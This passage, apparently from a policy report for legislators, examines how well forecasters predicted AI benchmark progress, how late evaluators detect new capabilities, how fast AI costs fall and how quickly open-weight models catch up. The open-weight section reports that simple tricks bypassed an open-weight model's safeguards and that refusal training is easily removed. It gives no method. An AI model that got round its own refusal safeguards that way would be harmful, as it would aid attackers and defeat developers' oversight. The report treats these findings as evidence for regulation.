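Across all 38 questions, the experts were about as accurate as the other group, and individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median did not beat the formula either.

A later survey produced better forecasts. Around the end of 2024, 421 readers of AI Digest, a site that explains AI to the public, forecast the year ahead. They were mostly junior, and 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI. They were also far from neutral, since half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

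| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

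Some rows of the table give two starting scores because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports 138 entries before the announcement and 275 after it. Most respondents could therefore base their FrontierMath forecasts on a score of 24% rather than 2%, which makes the near-perfect forecast of 40% less remarkable.

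Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, where they were too low. Some respondents argued from how hard the problems looked instead of extending the trend. Others gave too much weight to the possibility that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. On SWE-Bench Verified, their forecasts were too high, partly because they expected companies to train hard for such a prominent test.

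These results show why anyone drafting a threshold should be careful. Epoch AI first reported the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. Under a legal threshold of 70%, that correction would have changed the model's status from exempt to covered. The RE-Bench result covered only five of the seven problems, and it came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro because nobody had scored the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

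The fullest current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts: much-cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public get the same questions. On many questions, respondents give low, middle and high estimates with written reasons, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement among them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the panel's median alone does not show how wide the spread is.

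Most LEAP questions are still open, but the panel badly underestimated progress on an early one. In late 2025 it forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

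That looks like five years of expected progress within weeks, but the test was tiny. One reader of the post pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved only one problem each but three different ones between them. Each problem was worth almost seven percentage points, so the test is too small to base a statute on.

### Forecasts of time horizons and of overall pace

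On 14 January 2026, when the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of roughly 15 hours and an 80th percentile of roughly 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative, because METR had put Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

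METR's later results suggest that Cotra was right to think the forecast was too low. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in METR's November update, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A 40-hour week would be at the top of Cotra's January range and well above the 24-hour median, though the comparison is rough because METR had added longer tasks. The Opus 4.6 estimate that changed Cotra's mind was weak evidence on its own, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

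LEAP asked about the 80% horizon instead, in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The record at the start was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open and more than seven months of the forecast period remained, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

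The panel's longer forecast may turn out worse. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Getting from 3.1 hours to 8 takes 1.37 doublings. At the old rate of 210 days per doubling, models would reach eight hours in February 2027. Faisal gives the doubling time in METR's November update as about 3.6 months, and at that rate they would have reached it by October 2026. This evidence is inconclusive because METR's headline figures are for the 50% horizon and the tasks have changed. But growth would have to slow sharply and soon for the experts' date to be right.

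Forecasters can also overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared each measurable prediction for 2025 with the outcome and found that progress overall had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. For instance, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

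The 65% figure is an average over categories of prediction. If each prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%, but the graders thought this gave too much weight to compute, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions. The time-horizon result depends even more on how it is calculated. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as on the curve the AI Futures Project had published, but that curve contained an error, and against a corrected curve the figure was 1.04. People who grade their own forecasts can choose a flattering summary, but the AI Futures Project chose one of the harsher ones.

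### Forecasts of real achievements and harms

The LEAP experts also forecast whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, an achievement that no benchmark can substitute for. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven famous mathematics questions in 2000, and only one had been solved when the panel considered them in 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to, by 2040, but a quarter of the experts said more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, one of the remaining six, was proved with the help of AI.

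A 60% forecast that comes true gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but that score doesn't reflect when the event happened. If the experts' 60% had meant an equal chance in every year, it would have implied about 6% a year, and only about 8% by November 2026. A drafter who read "more likely than not by 2040" as permission to plan for the 2030s would have planned for too late a date, even though the forecast came true.

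The AI Digest survey covered harms only as judged by one company. Under its 2023 Preparedness Framework, a policy for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas. Respondents estimated the chance that the grade in each area would rise in 2025.

- Cybersecurity, from low to medium: 60%. It rose.
- Model autonomy, from low to medium: 65%. It rose.
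- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, from medium to high: 30%. It rose.
- Persuasion, from medium to high: 40%. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so the question had no answer.

The forecasts on the three questions that resolved have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time. The fourth question should interest legislators more, because a statute whose duties begin when a company classifies its own model as high-risk lets the company decide when they begin, and avoid them by abolishing the category.

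For biology, OpenAI's "high" grade required a model either to help an expert develop a new kind of threat or to give meaningfully better help to somebody with only basic training. Many respondents argued that truly novel threats were a long way off, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. The forecast missed because they did not expect the help to novices that Epoch AI judges GPT-5.2 provided. Epoch AI also points to an earlier study in which both superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI improves what people can do.

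*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) later provided direct evidence from a randomized laboratory trial with 153 novices. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

Both findings can be true. A model can give better answers to a beginner's questions without making the beginner's experiments work, because laboratory work also takes practical skill. And when success is rare, finding no significant difference is weaker evidence that AI makes no difference than it sounds. Suppose a trial has two groups of 76 people, and 5% succeed without AI and 10% with it. The difference of 5 percentage points has a standard error of 4.3 points, so the trial would usually miss a doubling of the success rate. A law on biological weapons would exist to prevent just such a doubling in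 the number of people able to make a pathogen.

The trial also tested models that their developers had replaced by the time the results appeared. A rule that waited for proof of uplift would not have started in February 2026, while one tied to OpenAI's own grade would have started in 2025. A legislature has good reason to accept the less exact trigger if starting early means some wasted testing but starting late could mean an epidemic. It could reasonably wait for the trial before starting a rule about hiring software, where the harm is reversible.

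### How late evaluators may notice

Any trigger works only when somebody measures the model. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, models the delay between a capability's arrival and its detection, using METR's time-horizon data to represent capabilities that keep improving. In the simulations, evaluators who keep their usual approach on a limited budget can detect a new capability substantially later than it arrives. Bova recommends wider use of METR's curve-fitting method, which reduces the lag.

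A tight budget can delay the finding that a model has reached a legal threshold. Suppose a law applies once a model completes half of all 16-hour tasks, and the evaluator can afford to test four of them. A model that has just reached that level will still solve at most one of the four in 5 cases out of 16, and the evaluator will then report that the threshold is some way off. Fitting a curve helps because it also uses results from dozens of cheaper, shorter tasks, which improve before results on the long ones do. This works only if performance on short tasks predicts performance on long ones, and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes gives some reason to doubt that it does.

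The interval between tests adds to the delay. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the evaluator tests every six months, a new capability goes untested for three months on average, during which horizons grow 1.8-fold. In the worst case, the delay is six months and horizons more than triple.

Real evaluations have all these problems. METR needs at least one to two weeks for each model and skips some releases; in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as unmeasured. Finished evaluations can also take time to be published. METR's (2026) summary for Claude Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, reported observations from 23 September. METR had access before the release, so Anthropic could use the findings at once, but a regulator who relied on the published summary would have received them 47 days later.

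Evaluators can also run out of hard tasks. METR (2026) changed its task suite in January 2026 and said that the new version had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a law had set its threshold at a 40-hour horizon, nobody could have said with confidence whether a model had reached it. METR would first have had to build longer tasks, as it did for its November update.

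### Which way the errors run

Broad panels have mostly underestimated AI capabilities. Participants in the 2022 tournament did so on all four test questions, as did LEAP's panel on programming in 2025 and very probably on time horizons in 2026. The forecasts that were too high came from people who already expected rapid progress, such as the AI 2027 group and, on SWE-Bench Verified, AI Digest's readers. Even those readers guessed too low on Cybench and biological risk, and expected about half the revenue that leading AI companies reached.

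How far ahead people forecast explains only part of the difference in accuracy. AI Digest's readers did well looking one year ahead, while the 2022 participants did badly looking two or three years ahead, which suggests that short forecasts are safer. But LEAP's programming forecast for 2026 also looked about a year ahead, and a model had passed it by early 2026. Attention to the trend seems to matter at least as much. The Cybench forecasters who were wrong had often ignored it, and in 2022 a formula that only extrapolated trends was as accurate as the crowd.

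No group of forecasters is clearly the most accurate. Experts did better than superforecasters on AI in 2022, but in 2026 superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks sooner than experts did. Among AI Digest's readers, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate over one year. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. Accurate forecasts of benchmarks a year ahead are therefore a poor reason to trust a forecaster's date for superintelligence.

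If a duty must be in force before a capability arrives, a committee should ask for the date by which forecasters see a 10% or 25% chance of the capability arriving, rather than the median date, and subtract the legislative lead time. A duty timed to even a perfectly calibrated median has a 50% chance of taking effect too late, and these medians have tended to fall after the capability arrived.

### The dispute over timelines

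People who follow this evidence closely still disagree by decades about when the largest capabilities will arrive, and some have changed their minds repeatedly. The AI Futures Project's timelines lengthened during 2025. Then, in April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give it up, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecast changed partly because Kokotajlo lowered the 80% time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) called it a huge weakness of the method that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

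The biggest shift followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the uncertainty range at about 1.3 to 3 times. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. By then, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. As recently as August, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of so large an acceleration by November below 4%.

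Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses different data and reaches nearly the opposite view. He compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real-work horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. Critics have suggested to Naam that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic has published less such data and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

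Much of the disagreement is about whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to work that requires judgment. METR's November update provides some evidence that it doesn't. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But an AI that is good only at writing code and running experiments can still speed up research a great deal if people supply the judgment.

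Another question is what happens after AI takes over its own research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation is closer than it seemed but thinks runaway acceleration is far from inevitable. Research needs both ideas and computing power for experiments, and a shortage of computing power could still slow progress, even though a doubling of speed has not yet reached that limit.

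LEAP's experts were much more cautious in the spring, before METR's report. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

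Most of the SAFE AI Act could hardly take effect before January 2029. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI will have overtaken the best human AI researchers at least a year earlier, when the emergency power to halt a model would be almost the only part of the law in force. On the LEAP median forecast, lawmakers would have about two decades to use and revise the Act's other measures before general human-level AI arrived.

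## How fast AI gets cheaper

Once a model can do something dangerous, the price of running it helps determine how many people can try. A legislature may decide that a capability needs no rule for ordinary users because only a government or a large company could pay for it, but the price could fall a hundredfold within a few years.

### Two prices

Users usually pay for AI by the token, a short piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a million tokens cost $37.50. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 beat GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, at 12 cents per million tokens. The price of that level of performance had fallen more than 300-fold in 21 months.

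The newest models, however, have not become cheaper to use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the cost of running models on a whole benchmark had stayed flat or risen, because newer models are larger and write much longer reasoning before they answer. For some models, one run of the software test SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars. The average list price of the models on sale also rose by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, according to Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*. A company's AI bill can therefore keep growing even as the price of what it bought last year falls.

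Part of the growth in spending on AI comes from using it for harder tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out that harder tasks often need more steps, and that further training lets models do tasks that earlier models could not do however much computing they used when run. A new capability may therefore be very expensive at first. For a legislator, that first price is mainly a starting point, because the price of the same capability will probably then start to fall.

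### Estimates of the first price

To measure the price of fixed performance, Epoch AI chooses a benchmark score and finds each model that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of those prices. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, six models qualify, at $37.50, $15, $6, $0.50, $0.13 and $0.12 per million tokens. The fitted line falls 40-fold a year. The first and last prices alone give a fall of about 27-fold a year, and the price hardly changed in the final seven months, so the 40-fold rate depends a good deal on how the line fits the six points.

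Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on six benchmarks fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. The data run from April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. The fastest declines all began after January 2024, and Epoch AI warned that they might not persist.

Epoch AI excluded reasoning models because they use many more tokens, so their price per token makes them look cheaper than they are. Gundlach and colleagues included them by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on the whole benchmark. Among models that offered the best performance for their cost, the cost of achieving a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on a mathematics test (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate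 for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold a year, but the interval was 0.7 to 32, so the cost may have risen. Gundlach and colleagues put the overall decline at 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

They give three reasons for getting a lower figure than Epoch AI: they count all the tokens, they start in April 2024 and so miss any early price collapse, and they use almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Like Epoch AI, they found that prices fell faster at higher levels of performance. The cost of achieving a score in the top band of GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the bottom band. If the cost of dangerous capabilities follows the same pattern as the cost of high test scores, it will fall fastest soon after those capabilities appear.

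Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports much slower declines. List prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, or 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold declines a year. Flagship prices had no clear trend, and an exponential curve explained only 3% of their variation. These figures do not hold quality constant. The tiers are mostly defined by price, with flagships above $5 per million input tokens, so a flagship-level model that a competitor sells for 40 cents counts as an economy model. The figures therefore show what sellers charge in each part of the market, but give little indication of what a fixed level of ability costs.

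Zhu holds quality constant by using a capability score built from 64 benchmarks. The price per token at a given capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%), a factor of only 1.7. All of that fall came in 2025, and half of it came in two months when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Other ways of handling errors in the capability score give factors from 1.4 to 2.4.

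The most recent estimate, from Epoch AI in September 2026, is much higher, at a 13-fold decline year over year. According to Zhu, the research behind that rate follows the cost of completing tasks since 2023 and allows for different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu's own data do not establish any decline in cost per task, but they can't be used to test the 13-fold figure because they include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data.

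The last column of this table applies each rate for two years to a task that costs $50,000 today. The rows based on token prices assume that the task keeps using the same number of tokens.

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Fall per year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, first study | Cheapest model at a given score, per token | April 2023 to March 2025 | 50-fold (median) | $20 |
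| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cost of completing tasks | Since 2023 | 13-fold | $300 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of reaching a given score on a whole benchmark | April 2024 to late 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold | $500 to $2,000 |
| Du, economy tier | List prices, quality not held constant | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9-fold | $14,000 |
| Zhu | List prices at a given capability, per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold | $18,000 |

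The estimates of 5-fold to 13-fold are probably the most relevant to a rule about misuse. An attacker pays for the whole task and needs only one cheap model that can do it, whereas Zhu's index describes the whole market. But all these estimates depend on benchmarks, and developers sometimes tune small models to do well on them. A cheap model that matches GPT-4's score may be worse at real work, in which case the price of the real ability has fallen more slowly than estimated.

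Zhu's data also suggest that extrapolating the early trend would have been a mistake. The lowest price among models above a fixed capability level, the measure closest to Epoch AI's first method, fell only 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year from January 2025 to July 2026, depending on the level. The levels differ from Epoch AI's, so the comparison is rough, but the decline was far slower than a projection of 50-fold a year.

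### Rules that assume only the rich can pay

Suppose the $50,000 task is searching a large company's software for a way to break in. A committee might reasonably conclude that few criminals would spend that much on an attempt that could fail. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, the same attempt would cost $5,000 to $10,000 after one year and $500 to $2,000 after two. It would cost about $110 to $700 after 32 months, the time between the EU choosing its compute threshold and when it could first fine model providers.

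The crossing-time formula for training compute also works for prices. A price P that falls by a factor of r each year reaches a budget B after ln(P/B) ÷ ln(r) years. The price reaches a budget of $1,000 in 2.4 years if it falls 5-fold a year, 1.7 years if it falls 10-fold, and nearly eight years at Zhu's rate. Depending on which of two credible estimates is used, the committee's assumption either fails before the law takes effect or still holds several legislatures later.

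Lower prices also let people try more often. If one attempt costs $50,000 today and each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, somebody with $50,000 has a 2% chance of succeeding. Two years later the same money buys 25 to 100 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% to 87%. A capability that evaluators dismissed as unreliable can become a practical threat even if the model doesn't improve.

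Price is only one barrier to misuse. The developer can also refuse suspicious requests and close accounts, unless the model's weights are freely available. For biological weapons, laboratory skills and equipment may remain expensive even when the AI's advice costs almost nothing. A committee that relies on cost to keep people out should specify whether it means the cost of using the AI or the cost of acting on its advice.

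### Dollar tests for training

Some bills set a threshold for the cost of training a model. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. The developer would have calculated the cost from average cloud computing prices at the start of training. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the $100 million threshold would have changed only with inflation.

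The dollar test reassured small companies that the bill would not apply to them. But as computing gets cheaper, $100 million pays for a larger training run, so the test exempts models it would once have covered. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of hardware performance falls by 30% a year. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations that initially costs $150 million would cost $105 million after one year and $73.5 million after two. The cost would fall below $100 million after about 14 months, and the law would no longer cover an identical model trained after that.

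After five years, $100 million would pay for about 4 × 10^26 operations, a fourfold rise in the effective threshold. Training runs that grew 5-fold a year would be more than 3,000 times as large by then. A dollar test therefore slows the growth in the number of covered models compared with a fixed compute threshold, but its effective threshold rises far more slowly than frontier training runs grow. If chip prices rose, the dollar test would start to cover smaller runs.

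Better training methods further weaken the link between training cost and capability. Du puts the training cost of DeepSeek-V3 at $5.4 million and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $340 million. The $100 million test would exempt DeepSeek-V3 despite its near-frontier performance. A dollar test is a poor way to find dangerous models, though it makes sense for a law that aims to spare companies with little money. Training cost also has little to do with how many people can afford to use a model afterwards.

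### How far ahead a cost forecast can go

The best evidence on how accurate cost forecasts are in general comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), *How predictable is technological progress?*. They took historical costs for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, and made forecasts from many past dates. Each forecast extended the trend of the previous five yearly changes, and they compared it with what happened. They tested 6,391 forecasts this way, up to 20 years ahead.

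In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock. A forecast then goes wrong for two reasons. The shocks add up over the horizon of h years, and the forecaster has estimated the trend from only m yearly changes, so any mistake in it grows with every year of the forecast. If K is the estimated standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the expected squared error, measured in units of K², is

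(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

The h term comes from the shocks, and the h²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend. People often quote only the second bracket, but the fraction in front matters a lot when the data series is short.

| Yearly changes in the data (m) | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | no finite value | no finite value | no finite value |
| 4 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 33.8 |
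| 16 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 7.6 |

Prices for models at GPT-4's level go back to March 2023, which gives three full yearly changes. The formula divides by zero when m, the number of changes, is 3. With so few changes, the estimate of K can be close to zero by chance, which makes ordinary errors very large relative to it.

Even a forecaster who knew K exactly and could ignore the fraction would face a wide range. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also less predictable, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. For a 5-fold annual decline in cost, that gives K = 1.24. The results below are only illustrative, because a 5-fold decline is well outside the range of their data. Their fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, improved only about 2.3-fold a year.

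| Years ahead | Central forecast for the $50,000 task | Range of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $2,400 to $42,000 |
| 2 | $2,000 | $200 to $19,000 |
| 5 | $16 | 17 cents to $1,500 |

The real ranges are probably wider. In Farmer and Lafond's data, a year of unusually fast progress tended to precede another one, and this roughly doubled the squared errors. The two-year range would then run from about $80 to $50,000, which includes the possibility that the cost doesn't fall at all. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs showed no significant improvement over the full record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop.

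Monthly prices would not solve the problem. This method estimates the trend as the last log price minus the first, divided by the time between them, so the prices in between don't affect it. They help only with estimating K, and they are awkward even for that, because AI prices barely change in most months and then change a lot when a new model comes out.

Forecasters can also predict cost from the total amount produced so far, on the theory that makers learn by doing. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that they usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. If a committee gets the same answer from both, that agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the methods' errors were unrelated.

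Longer records make longer forecasts possible. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in solar panel prices to estimate that there was only about a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. AI prices will not have a record that long until the 2050s. For now, even a two-year forecast is hard to support, and most AI laws need at least that long to take effect. A drafter can instead ask whether the rule would still make sense if the $50,000 task cost $200 when the law takes effect, and if it still cost $19,000.

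## How soon open-weight models catch up

A law can order the company that hosts a model to monitor users, block requests or withdraw the model, however cheap the model becomes. But such an order can control a dangerous capability only until somebody publishes the weights of a model that has it. That delay is the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability level and an open-weight model reaching it.

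### What a provider can no longer do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that even training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection once the developer publishes the weights, because people can often undo it easily.

Providers of closed models have already lost sole control of one dangerous capability, advanced hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was also strong at building such attacks. In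 their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. These researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, but the US government's testing centre, CAISI, had a similar result with the previous version. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused none of ten exploit-building tasks.

Duties on providers still have some value after that, because they cover whatever the best closed models can do that no open-weight model can. That set shifts to more advanced capabilities as both kinds of model improve. The lag also gives defenders time to prepare. For example, the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

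A legislature could also regulate the cloud companies that rent out the chips on which large open-weight models run, but that would work only temporarily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, reports that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

### How to measure the lag

The basic way to measure the lag is to count the days between a closed model reaching some score and an open-weight model matching it. The result depends on which score you choose.

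Suppose closed models score 50 on 1 January, 60 on 1 May and 70 on 1 September. On 1 November a developer publishes the weights of a model that scores 62, and no earlier open-weight model has reached 50. The first closed model to score at least 62 came out on 1 September, so the lag measured back from the new model is two months. But users of open-weight models waited six months for the May model's capabilities and ten months for the January model's.

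Most published figures measure back from an open-weight model to the date when closed models first reached its score, but a legislature usually needs to know how long open-weight models take to match the closed model that first had a capability. The two figures can differ widely. Time reported in 2024 that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the same model only 71 days behind, because closed models had first reached its score on his index 71 days earlier, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. A duty on providers that concerned GPT-4's abilities would have had force for about 16 months, rather than 71 days, before an open-weight model matched them.

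The lag grows by one day each day between open-weight releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December.

Epoch AI deals with this by averaging over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It compared the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores. It counted the open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average rose to six months. The choice of statistical test therefore matters as much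 to a drafter as most of the disagreements between research groups.

### The estimates so far

Epoch AI has published four main figures for the lag: about a year in November 2024, three months in October 2025, four months in May 2026, and six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. The first two can't be measurements of the same thing, so they don't show that the lag collapsed within a year. The three-month figure is an average from January 2023 to October 2025. If the lag had been a year throughout 2023 and 2024, that average would have been more than eight months, even with no lag afterwards.

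The three-month and four-month figures are easier to compare because both use the same index. The average gap in scores was 7 points in the first study and 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11) in the second, so the lag has probably changed little.

Government testers have generally found longer lags. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April, was about eight months behind the US frontier. It treated models like students and tasks like exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance p of solving it satisfies

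ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

CAISI fitted its capability scores to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, which means GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

Outside tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro show that its estimated lag behind closed models depends heavily on the choice of test. The table includes a figure from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks the lag using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

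| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, as read by CAISI | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated attack on a company network | worse than Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| CAISI, benchmarks in five subjects | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

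The sources also disagree about whether hacking ability spreads more slowly than general ability. Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking and four months for general ability. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. Its overall ability matched that of a model from December 2025, while its hacking ability matched that of one from February 2026. AISI also put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks, but nearly seven months behind on the simulated network attack.

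Estimates differ on whether open-weight models are catching up or falling further behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag peaked at nearly 10 months in December 2024 and has since fallen to 2–3.5 months. AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities also fell, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. But in a comparison across 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

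### Why the estimates disagree

In the comparison across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models lagged by roughly 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. One possible explanation is that developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, or tune their models to that style of problem. CAISI's results fit this explanation. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, they scored 42% and 78%.

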